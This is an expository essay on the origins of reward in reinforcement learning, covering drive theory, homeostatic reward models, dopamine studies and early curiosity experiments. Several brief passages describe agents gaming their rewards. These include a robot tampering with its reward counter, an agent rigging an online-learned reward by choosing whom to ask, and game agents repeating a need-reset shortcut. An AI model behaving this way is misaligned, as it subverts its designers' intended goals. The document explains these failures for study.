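# Where reward functions come from: intrinsic motivation and the optimal reward problem

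## What reward is, and the senses in which it can be internal

Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error. An agent, which may be a robot, a game-playing program or a model of part of an animal's brain, tries actions and receives a number, the reward, that scores how well it is doing. Over time it shifts toward the actions that earn more reward. Engineers use the method to build controllers and game-playing programs, while psychologists and neuroscientists use it to explain how animals learn from food, pain and praise.

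Reinforcement learning theory leaves the source of reward almost entirely open. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) observe in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that its algorithms run the same way whatever the source, as long as the rewards are bounded. They consider this a strength, because one framework can cover both a thirsty animal and a chess program, but also a weakness, because it postpones the question of why an agent should find one thing rewarding and another not. A designer usually chooses what is rewarding for an artificial agent, while evolution determines it for an animal. Work on this question ranges from theories of hunger and thirst in the 1940s to programs that search for reward functions automatically, and it bears on the broader claim that intelligence in general is fundamentally a matter of maximizing reward.

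### The learning loop

A robot collects empty drink cans in an office. At every step it is in some *state*, here just its battery level, full or low, and it takes an *action*. It searches for cans when the battery is full, and can either search or return to its charger when the battery is low. A search on a full battery always yields one can and leaves the battery low. A search on a low battery yields a can three times out of four and leaves the battery low; otherwise the battery dies, and somebody has to carry the robot to its charger, where it starts again on a full battery. If the robot returns to the charger by itself, the trip takes one step, fills the battery and yields no can.

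The designer's *reward function* turns these events into numbers: +1 for a can, −2 for a rescue, 0 for a step spent recharging. The number that reaches the robot's learning process at each step is the *reward signal*. A *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing actions, such as "recharge whenever the battery is low". The robot's task is to find the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of its rewards over time, in which later rewards usually count for less:

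G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts on a full battery and recharges whenever it runs low receives rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, for a return of about 5.26. A robot that never chooses to recharge has an expected return of about 4.49.

In the low state, searching brings an average reward of 0.25 and recharging brings none, so a robot that looked only one step ahead would search. But the expected return is about 4.74 if the robot recharges and 3.88 if it keeps searching. A *value function* is the agent's learned estimate of the expected return from a state, or from an action in a state. Most reinforcement learning methods use it to choose actions.

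Formally, the can-collecting task is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that matters for what comes next. Sensorimotor AI's *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts a talk in which the researcher David Abel points out that the field has a standard model of the environment, with many variants, but no standard model of the agent. That imbalance may help explain why reward came to be treated as part of the environment, since the reward function is one of the five items that define the task.

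Singh and colleagues' experiments use *Q-learning*, an algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the expected return after taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves that estimate a fraction α of the way toward the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_b Q(s′, b)]. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one to keep learning about the alternatives.

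### Two hypotheses about reward

A designer can write a great many aims into a reward function, so researchers have come to treat reward as a general language for goals. The strongest form of this view is the *reward hypothesis* of Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can well be thought of as maximizing the expected value of the cumulative sum of a scalar signal that the agent receives. Using the expected value allows for chance, and using the cumulative sum allows the agent to give up reward now for more later. Requiring a scalar, or single number, is more demanding, because an agent with several concerns, such as food and safety, must be able to trade them off on one scale. The hypothesis holds only for goals that satisfy certain axioms.

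*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes, by contrast, the *reward-is-enough hypothesis*, which holds that all the abilities that make up intelligence serve a single end, getting as much reward as possible from the environment. Its leading example is a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. To keep hunger down, the squirrel has to tell good nuts from bad, handle them, plan where to bury them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels about them. Perception, motor control, planning, memory and a kind of social intelligence all serve this one simple reward, so nobody has to set a separate goal for each.

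Silver and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing the reward hypothesis, which concerns what rewards can express, with the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which concerns the abilities that arise when an agent pursues a reward. Someone could accept that every goal has a matching reward function but doubt that pursuing any simple one would produce language or science. Silver and colleagues claim that such abilities arise from many different, quite ordinary rewards, provided that the environment is rich enough. They exclude cases where a designer rewards the desired behaviour directly, for instance by rewarding a program each time it labels an object correctly, because this can always induce the behaviour and would make their claim trivial. They also suggest that the choice of reward may not matter much, since a squirrel that minimized pain or maximized its lifespan would need much the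 same skills.

Both hypotheses rest on a definition of intelligence that Silver and colleagues take from John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence: "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". If every goal amounts to maximizing reward, then intelligence amounts to skill at maximizing reward. The argument depends heavily on the word "goals", and McGill University's course slides *Reward is Enough* suggest "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a possibly better title. The argument doesn't explain whose goals these are or how they got into the reward function.

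### Where the critic sits

Researchers call whatever computes the reward the *critic*. Singh and colleagues drew two diagrams of where it might sit. In the usual one, the agent sends actions to the environment, which contains the critic and sends back states and rewards. This suits the can-collecting robot well enough, because one can picture the critic as a counter on the recycling bin. But they consider the diagram "seriously misleading" as a picture of animals, whose environments don't supply numerical rewards.

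Their second diagram, adapted from a 2004 paper by Barto, Singh and Nuttapong Chentanez, splits the environment in two. The external environment is the world beyond the skin. The internal environment is everything in the body except the learner itself, including the critic. It receives sensations from the external environment and supplies the agent with states and rewards. The agent sends back decisions, which the muscles turn into actions on the world. The agent is now a small box inside the organism. Barto (2012) states in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that this box represents the component that handles reward-based learning, not a whole animal or robot. An "action" in this sense may be invisible to an onlooker, such as the secretion of a hormone.

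On this view, every reward signal arises inside the organism, in animals through structures such as the dopamine system. Singh and colleagues conclude that "all rewards are internal" and that distinguishing internal from external rewards is not useful.

This sounds odd if "reward" means an object such as a biscuit. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer journal paper by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, therefore adopts a distinction from the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz. For Schultz, rewards are "objects or events that make us come back for more", while reward signals are the output of reward neurons in the brain. What reinforcement learning calls reward is a signal, so the reward is the +1 and the can is only an object. The distinction matters because the same object can produce different signals. A glass of water produces a strong signal in a thirsty animal and a weak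 one in an animal that has just drunk. A signal can also occur without an object, as in Barto's example of recalling a memory.

The reward that the critic issues is different from the reward that the agent learns to expect. *Primary reward* is reward that evolution or a designer fixed before the agent's life began. *Secondary reward* is reward that a stimulus acquires during the agent's life because it predicts primary reward, as the click of a feeder does for a laboratory rat. The can-collecting robot, for example, gets no reward for docking at its charger. But it learns to expect a higher return from a full battery than from a low one, and the jump in its expectations when it docks strengthens the habit of docking. The part of the agent that makes these predictions is confusingly called the *adaptive critic*. It is inside the agent and changes with experience, whereas the critic in the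 diagrams is outside the agent and applies a rule that the agent did not learn.

Sutton and Barto, whose textbook established the older diagram, draw the agent's boundary at the limit of its control. Anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment, even if it is inside the same body and the agent knows exactly how it works. A person can likewise know how a Rubik's cube turns and still be unable to solve it. tarun360's *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* quotes the textbook on why this applies to the reward function, which defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". Otherwise, a robot rewarded for finding cans could give itself +1 whenever it liked and would have no need to look for them.

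The same blog post sets out an objection to this convention and credits the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg and the researcher Hadi Vafaii with having put it best. The objection is that no animal has direct access to the world. A brain receives electrical spikes from other neurons and has to infer from them what is out there. It constructs colour, for example, from the wavelengths of light that reach the eye. On this view, reward is also constructed by the brain. The world contains nuts and predators, and the animal has to work out from changes in the world how good or bad they are for it. A faithful model would therefore put the reward mechanism in the agent.

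The objection is right about animals, and Sutton and Barto themselves say that natural and artificial learners presumably compute reward inside their bodies. Much of the dispute is over the word "agent", which the objectors use for the whole creature and the textbook uses for the learning component. The objection also shows that a real critic can be wrong about whether things are going well, because it has to infer this from sensors that can fail or mislead it. The usual diagram makes this easy to miss, because the reward coming from its environment box is correct by definition. Silver and colleagues' own second example, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, also has a critic that can be wrong, since they suggest that a human might judge the cleanliness by occasional inspection.

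### Why the boundary can move

Moving the boundary between agent and environment doesn't change the mathematics. Barto writes the state as a pair, s = (sⁱ, sᵉ), where sⁱ describes conditions inside the organism and sᵉ describes the world around it. Suppose the reward is 1 for eating a meal when hungry and 0 for eating one when full. We can describe this as an agent whose own hunger determines the reward for a meal, or as an agent in an environment that includes hunger. Both descriptions give the Q-learning update the same state, action, reward and next state, so the agent learns the same estimates and behaves the same way. Singh and colleagues treat hunger this way in a simulation whose state has four coordinates: two for the creature's position on a grid, one for hunger and one for thirst. The can-collecting robot's battery is likewise a part of the robot's body that the formalism counts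 as environment.

Hunger must be represented somewhere in the state. If the designer leaves it out, the same meal gives a reward of 1 on one occasion and 0 on another, and the agent can't detect why. The Markov property fails, and the agent learns an average that is wrong both when it is hungry and when it is full.

This freedom explains how Satinder Singh could co-author both the 2009 paper, which treats all rewards as internal, and the 2021 paper, which treats reward as a special observation that the environment emits. In the latter, Silver and colleagues define the agent as the decision-making entity alone and assign everything else, including the body, to the environment, so the squirrel's hunger is part of the environment by definition.

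The choice still has practical consequences, which Mathewson (2024) discusses in *The Reward Problem*, a workshop paper from Google DeepMind. When reward belongs to the environment, researchers can run several agents in it and compare their scores against a single standard. When each agent carries its own reward, researchers lose that comparison, but whoever builds the environment no longer has to supply a reward. This advantage matters more as agents leave the laboratory because, as Mathewson remarks, nobody programs the world, whereas programmers write the reward into a video game along with everything else in it.

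### Four questions in one word

Singh, Lewis and Barto call all reward internal, while Sutton and Barto call it external. These descriptions are compatible because "internal" can answer four separate questions. For the can-collecting robot, we can change the answer to any one of these questions without changing the others.

Reward can be computed inside or outside the machine that learns from it. Suppose an engineer moves the can counter from the recycling bin into the robot's chest. The reward is now internal to the robot in the sense of the second diagram, but the robot receives the same numbers for the same events and learns the same policy. So the fact that animals compute their own reward does not by itself affect how they learn or what they end up pursuing.

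Who chose the function is a separate question. For artificial agents, Mathewson says that people did in practically every case so far. In the classic exercise of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the researchers who built the simulation wrote a few lines of code that reward the agent for keeping the pole up. Sony's engineers, training a program to race cars in the game *Gran Turismo*, first rewarded it for progress around the track. They found that it would stay behind a fast opponent and collect its reward safely, so they added a reward for overtaking. That program could carry its reward function in its own memory without having chosen it. An animal doesn't choose its reward function either, since evolution built its critic before it was born. The can company could likewise write its robot's reward function by hand or let a program try out thousands of candidates and choose one, and both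 procedures could produce the same function.

A reward function can also be internal in its content, meaning that it refers to the agent's own condition. The company could reward its robot for a high battery level, or for entering rooms whose contents the robot had failed to predict. Barto calls conditions like the first "vegetative" and conditions like the second "informational", since surprise depends on what an agent has already learned. Psychologists distinguish *intrinsic reward*, for an activity such as exploring or playing, from *extrinsic reward*, for a specific outcome such as food. Barto finds that this distinction does not match the one between internal and external conditions, because the effect of food, the standard extrinsic reward, depends on how hungry the animal is, and something in the outside world usually triggers curiosity, the standard intrinsic motive. In Barto's view,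 rewards run along a continuum from clearly extrinsic to clearly intrinsic.

Sutton and Barto's convention addresses the remaining question of whether the agent can change the reward function. An ordinary reinforcement learner cannot. It constantly revises its value function, and so acquires new secondary rewards, but the rule that issues primary reward stays the same. There are at least two exceptions. In *reward tampering*, the agent finds a way to act on the critic or the critic's sensors, as the robot would if it learned to trip the can counter with its own arm. The designer may also deliberately leave the reward function unfinished and have the agent learn it from feedback as it goes along.

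A 2020 conference paper, *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyses this second arrangement and finds that an agent can gain by influencing what it learns. For example, the robot might have to learn from office staff whether to collect cans or bottles. Cans are easier to find, and the morning staff prefer cans while the evening staff prefer bottles. A robot that maximizes the reward it expects to end up with will ask in the morning. In the paper's terms, a learning process is *unriggable* if the agent cannot push it toward an easier reward function. It is *uninfluenceable* if learning the reward function consists of learning facts about the environment that hold whatever the agent does. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the converse also holds if the set of possible environments is large enough. The robot's learning process has neither property, because the answer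 depends on when it asks. It would have both if there were a fact about what the company wanted and the staff's answers served only as evidence of it.

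## Reward from bodily needs: drive reduction and homeostasis

An animal stays alive only while its temperature, blood sugar, water and salt remain within narrow limits. *Homeostasis* is the regulation that keeps them there. If evolution built a critic into the body, an obvious rule is to reward events that bring these quantities back toward their proper levels. Psychologists worked out a version of this idea decades before reinforcement learning became a field.

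### Hull's drive theory

Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, set out the most influential version in *Principles of Behavior* (1943). In his account, a rat that has not eaten for a day lacks nutrients, and this deficit, or need, gives rise to a *drive*, hunger. The drive energizes behaviour, so the rat moves about and tries things. If it presses a lever and food drops out, eating reduces the deficit and with it the drive. This reduction strengthens the link between the sight of the lever and pressing it, so the rat is more likely to press the next time it is hungry near a lever.

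Hull recognized only a few primary drives, which Singh and colleagues list as hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain. In his theory, every other motive, including the desire for money or praise, was learned through association with these bodily needs. Part of this learning was what Hull called secondary reinforcement, in which a stimulus paired with a reward, such as the click of a feeder, becomes rewarding itself. Animals can learn new drives in a similar way, so that a place where one was once hurt arouses a drive to leave. Later experiments on curiosity in rats and monkeys gave strong evidence against the claim that all motives come from bodily needs.

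The theory was quantitative. Hull (1949), in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, a revision of the system, multiplied five quantities to get the strength of a learned response:

E = D × V × K × J × H

H is the strength of the habit, which grows with each reinforced trial toward a ceiling of 1. D is the drive, V depends on the intensity of the stimulus that prompts the response, K grows with the weight of the food, and J shrinks as the food is delayed. Because the terms multiply, a perfectly trained rat with no drive doesn't respond. On Hull's figures, hunger peaks after about 59 hours without food and then declines, and by about 100 hours the starving animal barely responds.

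Hull's 1949 wording ties reinforcement to a fall in the nerve signals that indicate a need, not in the need itself. The two usually fall together, but several of the experiments below depend on cases where they don't.

### Drive as a distance

Hull's theory says what reinforces a response but not how an animal plans a long series of actions to get it. Reinforcement learning has the opposite gap, since it explains the learning and takes the reward as given. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, joined the two. They describe the body as a list of numbers, H = (h₁, …, h_N), one for each regulated quantity, and give each number an ideal value, its *setpoint* h*. Drive is the distance of the body from its setpoints:

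D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + … + |h_N* − h_N|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The exponents n and m control the shape of the function. If an outcome such as a meal changes the body by K, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

With n = m = 2, drive is straight-line (Euclidean) distance. Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. Its drive is √(9 + 16) = 5. A drink that removes the whole water deficit leaves a drive of 3, so the reward is 2. A meal that removes the whole food deficit leaves a drive of 4, so the reward is 1. The same meal would give a reward of 3 to an animal that wasn't thirsty. A meal twice as large would give no reward, because it would leave the animal as far above its food setpoint as it had been below. By contrast, earlier models multiplied the size of a meal by the animal's hunger, so a double portion always gave twice the reward.

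Any reinforcement learning algorithm can learn from this reward if the agent's state includes the condition of its body. The fall in drive is the primary reward. The value function assigns value to the clicks, levers and places that predict this reward, which provides a mechanism for what Hull called secondary reinforcement.

### Why later rewards have to count for less

Keramati and Gutkin's central result is that an agent that maximizes this reward also keeps its body as stable as it can. Call the drive at successive steps D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on. The rewards are D₀ − D₁, D₁ − D₂ and so on, and for a path that ends at the setpoint their discounted sum works out as

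G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, the drive it starts with, so the policy with the highest return is the one that minimizes the discounted sum of future deviations.

With γ = 0.9, the hungry and thirsty animal does better to drink first, since that removes the larger deviation sooner. If it drinks first, its drive goes from 5 to 3 to 0, and its return is 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7. If it eats first, its drive goes from 5 to 4 to 0, and its return is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. Without discounting (γ = 1), both orders give a return of 5. The factor (1 − γ) is then zero, so the return doesn't depend on the route, and an animal could drift to the edge of death and recover without reducing its return. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a hill walk in which every step down gains what a step up loses, so the total depends only on where the walk starts and ends.

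The best way to keep the body near its setpoints may still move it further from them for a while. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) gives the example of fever, which pushes temperature away from its setpoint but helps to end an infection that would otherwise disturb the body for longer.

Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals discount the future because physiological stability requires it, but this is less convincing than their equation. In the reviews *eLife* published of their paper, one referee objected that discounting solves a problem that exists only in the formalism. The argument uses the example of an animal that heats up to 45°C and cools down again, which no animal would survive. The referee thought animals were more likely to discount the future because it is uncertain. The need for discounting also arises from rewarding *changes*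 in drive. An agent that received a penalty equal to its drive at every step of a finite life would care about the route even without discounting.

One way to make deficits dangerous again is to have them impair the agent. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), the worse a simulated agent's internal state, the harder it becomes for the agent to repair it. Keramati and Gutkin instead tested in simulation whether an agent would reach a lethal state before it had learned to avoid it. The agent started 30 units from its setpoint with no prior knowledge and could move one unit at a time. In a million trials it never strayed beyond 40 units, because each step outward brought a small punishment that made the next one less likely. This suggests that such an agent can avoid gradual dangers such as overheating, but the result doesn't extend to sudden ones such as falling off a cliff.

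### What the exponents predict

Keramati and Gutkin require n > m > 1 for their behavioural predictions, which rules out Euclidean distance. With n = 4 and m = 2, for instance, the drive from a single need is the square of the deficit. One unit of food then gives a reward of 7 to an animal that is 4 units short (16 − 9) but only 3 to an animal that is 2 units short (4 − 1). Under Euclidean distance, the reward would be 1 for both. The squared version fits experiments in which rats must press a lever more times for each successive reward, and hungrier rats keep going longer before they give up.

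The same curve makes the agent avoid risk. An animal 4 units short of food gets a reward of 12 from a guaranteed 2 units, but an average of only 8 from a coin toss between 4 units and none. When m > 1, needs compete, as thirst did with the meal in the earlier example. Keramati and Gutkin point to findings that hunger suppresses sexual behaviour and that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

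The curve also explains why an animal would prepare for a disturbance, which Hull's theory had trouble explaining because there is no deficit yet to reduce. *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, an earlier paper by Keramati and Gutkin, considers an animal that is warned of cold. Suppose the cold will lower its temperature by 2 degrees. If the animal waits, its temperature is off from the ideal by 0 and then by 2, and the squares add up to 4. If it shivers in advance and warms up by 1 degree, it is off by 1 both times, and the squares add up to 2. With γ just below 1, the best response is to make up about half of the expected drop beforehand.

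These successes are weaker evidence than they look, because Keramati and Gutkin chose the range of exponents to produce patterns psychologists already knew about. Another *eLife* referee complained that such free parameters undermine any claim about how an animal *ought* to behave. A riskier prediction concerns how an animal pressing a lever for food responds when the portion suddenly falls from 1 gram to an eighth of a gram. If the animal only acts to stay above a threshold, it should switch directly to a faster steady rate. If it aims to stay close to a setpoint, it should wait its usual interval, find the portion too small, and press in a short burst to catch up.

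### Taste, water and the signals of need

Keramati and Gutkin ran simulations of the model, without estimating its parameters from data, and compared the resulting patterns with older experiments. In one of these, experimenters gave rats the same distinctive cue each day before injecting them with alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop was large on the first day and had faded by the eighth. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. The simulated agents could respond to the cue either by warming up or by doing nothing, and they learned to warm up.

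The other experiment poses a serious problem for drive reduction, because thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach, although both relieve thirst equally. Dopamine neurons, whose bursts of activity many neuroscientists regard as the brain's learning signal, also respond to food at once, long before digestion reduces any deficit. Keramati and Gutkin therefore let the agent estimate the effect of an outcome from its taste and feel. This estimate determines the reward, while the real intake determines the state of the body. In the simulation, the agent that drinks by mouth pecks more and more, then stops as it reaches its setpoint, and the agent with the stomach tube never learns to peck. On this account, saccharin is rewarding because the agent estimates from its taste that it will supply calories, which it doesn't.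 *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* extends the approach to the dopamine response to salt.

A more recent experiment changed the other input to the calculation, the brain's reading of its own need. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) trained eleven mice on two tones, one signaling food and the other water. After a night without food, the mice earned their reward on 68% of food trials and 29% of water trials. After a night without water, they earned it on 28% of food trials and 70% of water trials. Dopamine neurons also responded more strongly to the tone for whichever reward the mouse lacked, even though most of the individual neurons responded to both tones.

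The researchers then took mice with free access to food and artificially activated their AgRP neurons, hypothalamic cells that normally become active when an animal goes without food. Average responses to the food tone rose from 2.4 to 6.1 standard deviations above baseline, and the response across the recorded neurons exceeded that of mice that were actually hungry. Responses to the water tone didn't change significantly. These mice had no deficit to reduce, so their dopamine system was following a signal of need rather than the need itself, much as Hull's 1949 wording would suggest.

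The result strongly supports the idea that reward depends on specific needs. A model that simply multiplied food by hunger would predict it too, so it isn't evidence for Keramati and Gutkin's formula in particular. If needs compete, artificial hunger should also have weakened the response to the water tone, but mice that weren't thirsty already responded weakly to that tone, which left little room for a decrease.

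Keramati and Gutkin's model assumes that the agent observes its internal state perfectly. *Homeostasis after injury*, a 2026 model of pain, instead has the agent infer its condition from noisy signals.

### Drives for machines

Engineers have adopted the scheme because it produces behaviour without a reward from outside the agent. Yoshida and colleagues describe simulated creatures that learned to move their whole bodies as a by-product of regulating their internal states, and robots that learned in the real world from the same kind of reward.

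The mechanism doesn't need a body, as experiments by the computer scientist Chase Metoyer demonstrate. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) gives game-playing agents invented needs to explore, to grasp and to open. In one game the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Each need starts at 0.5, grows with time and has a setpoint of zero. Picking something up or opening a door reduces the corresponding need to zero, while each new view lowers the need to explore by 0.1. Drive is the sum of the squares of the three needs. In Keramati and Gutkin's notation this is n = 2 and m = 1, so the needs don't compete.

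Such a drive can be very effective. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) reports that all 20 agents with these needs solved a harder game, in which only the key counted toward grasping and only the locked door toward opening. In preliminary runs on that game, agents trained on the game's own reward, with or without a novelty bonus, averaged success rates of about 5% at best. But when agents in the earlier study were given an easy action that reset their needs, they learned to keep repeating it and stopped solving the game, even though solving it would have earned them more reward. A drive whose parameters came from an automated search failed in a similar way. Animals usually can't restore their blood sugar so easily, so they have to do something useful to reduce the drive.

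### Where setpoints come from

Metoyer chose a setpoint of zero and a squared drive function with the tasks in mind. Animals have no such designer, and the theory takes the setpoint and the shape of the drive as given, though both affect behaviour. Keramati and Gutkin's drive penalizes a surplus as much as a shortage. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes a variant that penalizes only shortages, so an agent built that way would have no reason to stop eating when full.

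An observer also can't easily infer the setpoint from an animal's behaviour. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus T to the reward for very tasty food, and their simulated agent settles above its setpoint. With a squared drive, this bonus has exactly the same effect as raising the setpoint by T/(2K), where K is the food's nutritional content, or making the agent underestimate its reserves by that amount. Some physiologists doubt that the body stores a setpoint and think that weight, for example, settles wherever opposing processes balance. Keramati and Gutkin reply that such a balance can still be described as a setpoint. That is mathematically fair, but it gives up the claim that the number exists somewhere in the brain.

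Setpoints may also move. *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017) extended the theory to drug use, and Yoshida and colleagues note that such a model produces escalating intake. But if experience shifts the setpoint, something must determine how far and in which direction it moves.

Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the drive function comes from evolution. In their account, drive measures how improbable a bodily state is for a member of the species, so the setpoint is the most common state and drive rises steeply in states where survivors are rarely found. This would explain the shape of the function, although the states in which animals are found depend partly on the drives they already have. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, observe that homeostatic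 theories ultimately rely on evolution for both the setpoints and the drive functions. They see drives more as limits to stay within than as quantities to minimize.

However, evolution selects for reproduction, and stability matters only as far as it serves that end. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that a parent may sacrifice its own body for its young, and that their theory covers only rewards tied to a regulated quantity, which leaves out social contact and novelty. Social contact may turn out to be regulated too, since Yoshida and colleagues cite evidence of a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that regulates it much as other circuits regulate food and water. Keramati and Gutkin proposed no such quantity for novelty.

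## Why psychologists added curiosity to the list of motives

Novelty was a problem for drive theory even in Hull's lifetime. Around 1950 experimenters began to report that animals worked hard for things that met no bodily need. Psychologists had largely ignored such behaviour until then, as Daniel Berlyne recalls in *Curiosidad y exploracion* (1970), the Spanish version of a 1966 article in *Science*.

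### Puzzles, windows and grids

In 1950 Harry Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer gave rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle held shut by latches. Opening it brought no food or water. The monkeys worked at it for many hours anyway and learned to open it without mistakes. The term "intrinsically motivated" apparently comes from a paper that Harry Harlow published the same year.

Robert Butler, who worked with Harlow, found that monkeys would also work for something to look at. In the experiment, as Judson Brown describes it in *The Motivation of Behavior* (1961), a monkey sat alone in a dim box with opaque walls and two small doors, one yellow and one blue. Only the blue door was unlocked, and a monkey that pushed it open could look out at the laboratory for about 30 seconds. The monkeys learned to choose the blue door, and most went on opening it for hours. The longer they had gone with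 nothing to see, the more often they opened it. Macmillan's textbook *Brain Maintenance* adds that a toy train was a stronger incentive than a bowl of fruit.

Henry Nissen found in 1930 that rats would even cross an electrified grid to explore unfamiliar territory. Barto also cites evidence that hungry rats sometimes explore a new space before they eat. Exploration could also reinforce other behaviour. K. C. Montgomery's rats learned which arm of a Y-shaped maze led to a large box full of wooden blocks, although it contained no food.

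Saccharin posed a different problem because it tastes sweet but has no calories, and most of it passes through the body unchanged. In 1950 Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby showed that hungry rats would still learn a maze to get it. If the rats liked sweetness only because it had accompanied nourishment in the past, saccharin should have lost its appeal once no nourishment followed. It didn't, so Sheffield and Roby concluded that the taste was itself a primary reward. Keramati and Gutkin's explanation of saccharin works only if experience fails to correct the agent's estimate.

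### A reward without an object

One of these discoveries began with a surgical mistake. *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015) recounts how James Olds, a psychologist new to brain surgery, was learning from Peter Milner in Montreal how to implant electrodes in rats. Olds aimed for the midbrain and hit the forebrain. He let the rat loose on a table top and switched on the current whenever the rat was in a particular corner, and it kept going back there. When he chose a different spot, the rat came to prefer that one. Olds and Milner then let rats deliver the current themselves by pressing a bar, and published the results in 1954.

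In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) describes rats pressing a pedal that delivered at most half a second of current per press. Rats that had got used to the box pressed about five times an hour or less with the current off, but at least 200 times an hour with it on, and up to 7,000 times at the most effective sites. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Well-fed rats also crossed a grid to reach a second pedal, enduring far more painful shocks than rats that hadn't eaten for a day would endure for food.

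In the version of drive theory that Olds disputed, a drive is intense stimulation of the nervous system, and reward is a reduction in that stimulation. But electrical current to the brain added stimulation, and rats worked to get more of it. Of the 76 sites Olds tested across the midbrain and forebrain, stimulation attracted the rats at 36 and repelled them at 11.

This refutes the claim that reward is always a fall in stimulation. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that the brain normally calculates reward from changes in bodily need, because an electrode may bypass the calculation. Olds thought that the current excited cells that normally respond to rewards such as food and sex. In that case, the rat was like the can-collecting robot tripping its own counter. The experiment shows that a reward signal can drive behaviour even when nothing useful has happened, but it isn't evidence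 for curiosity.

### Was exploration a learned reward?

Drive theorists responded to the exploration experiments by arguing that an animal finds food by looking around, so looking around could become a secondary reward, like the click of a feeder. A view of the laboratory might have attracted Butler's monkeys because they had seen food and companions all their lives.

One difficulty is that children explore soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to food or comfort, as Barto, Singh and Lewis point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*. Berlyne showed pairs of patterns to 14 infants between three and nine months old and found that they tended to look first at the pattern with more internal structure. In other experiments, newborns looked longest at a 2-by-2 checkerboard, while eight-week-olds preferred a moderately complex one and 20-week-olds a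 24-by-24 one. A 20-week-old has been fed hundreds of times, but it is hard to see how feeding could have taught it to prefer finer checkerboards.

The other difficulty is that exploration doesn't extinguish as a secondary reward should. A rat stops working for the click of a feeder if food never follows it. According to Singh and colleagues, the opportunity to explore stays rewarding without any further pairing with food or another primary reward. Animals do lose interest in a particular object, but Brown notes that this happens when the object stays, whereas an expectation of food fades when the food is taken away.

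Neither finding is conclusive by itself. For an adult animal, looking around still leads to food outside the experiment, so the pairing never stops. But drive theorists also failed to find the learned motive. In 1954, Arlo Myers and Neal Miller, who had worked with Hull at Yale, tried to demonstrate a drive that rats had learned through hunger. They found no sign of one, although their rats readily learned to open a door just to get into the other half of a box.

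Psychologists agreed that exploration helps animals survive, but the question was whether each animal learns the value of exploring or evolution has made exploring rewarding in itself. Singh and colleagues conclude that most of the evidence favours evolution. On this view, curiosity is a primary reward in reinforcement learning terms, like food.

### A drive theorist's doubts

Brown, who thought Hull's theory was probably the most useful one available, accepted the observations but doubted that they required a curiosity drive. He thought the explanation was too often circular. Researchers credited curiosity if a rat approached a strange object and fear if it stayed away, and they seldom measured an object's novelty except by whether the animal explored it.

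Harlow held that things outside the box aroused a drive to look at them, but Brown also pointed out that the monkey in the window experiment couldn't see those things until it had opened the door, so something else must have made it push. It might have heard the other monkeys, or being shut in a dim box might have made it anxious, in which case the view was rewarding because it brought relief. Monkeys did not learn to open the door for a view of a large dog, which fits the anxiety explanation. In many of the rat experiments, exploring also gave the rats more space, so they may just have wanted to get out. When Chapman and Levy controlled for space, novelty was still reinforcing, but the effect disappeared in hungry rats. This suggests that curiosity doesn't generally override hunger, even if it does in some rats when they first enter a new place.

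Relief from anxiety doesn't explain why a toy train attracts a monkey more than fruit does. Berlyne's experiments on human adults avoid several of Brown's objections. Berlyne showed people two drawings of animals side by side, ten times in a row. One drawing stayed the same and the other changed every time. People spent less and less time looking at the repeated drawing and more looking at the new one. They weren't trying to escape from a box, and Berlyne had decided beforehand which drawing counted as novel.

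### Berlyne and the right amount of novelty

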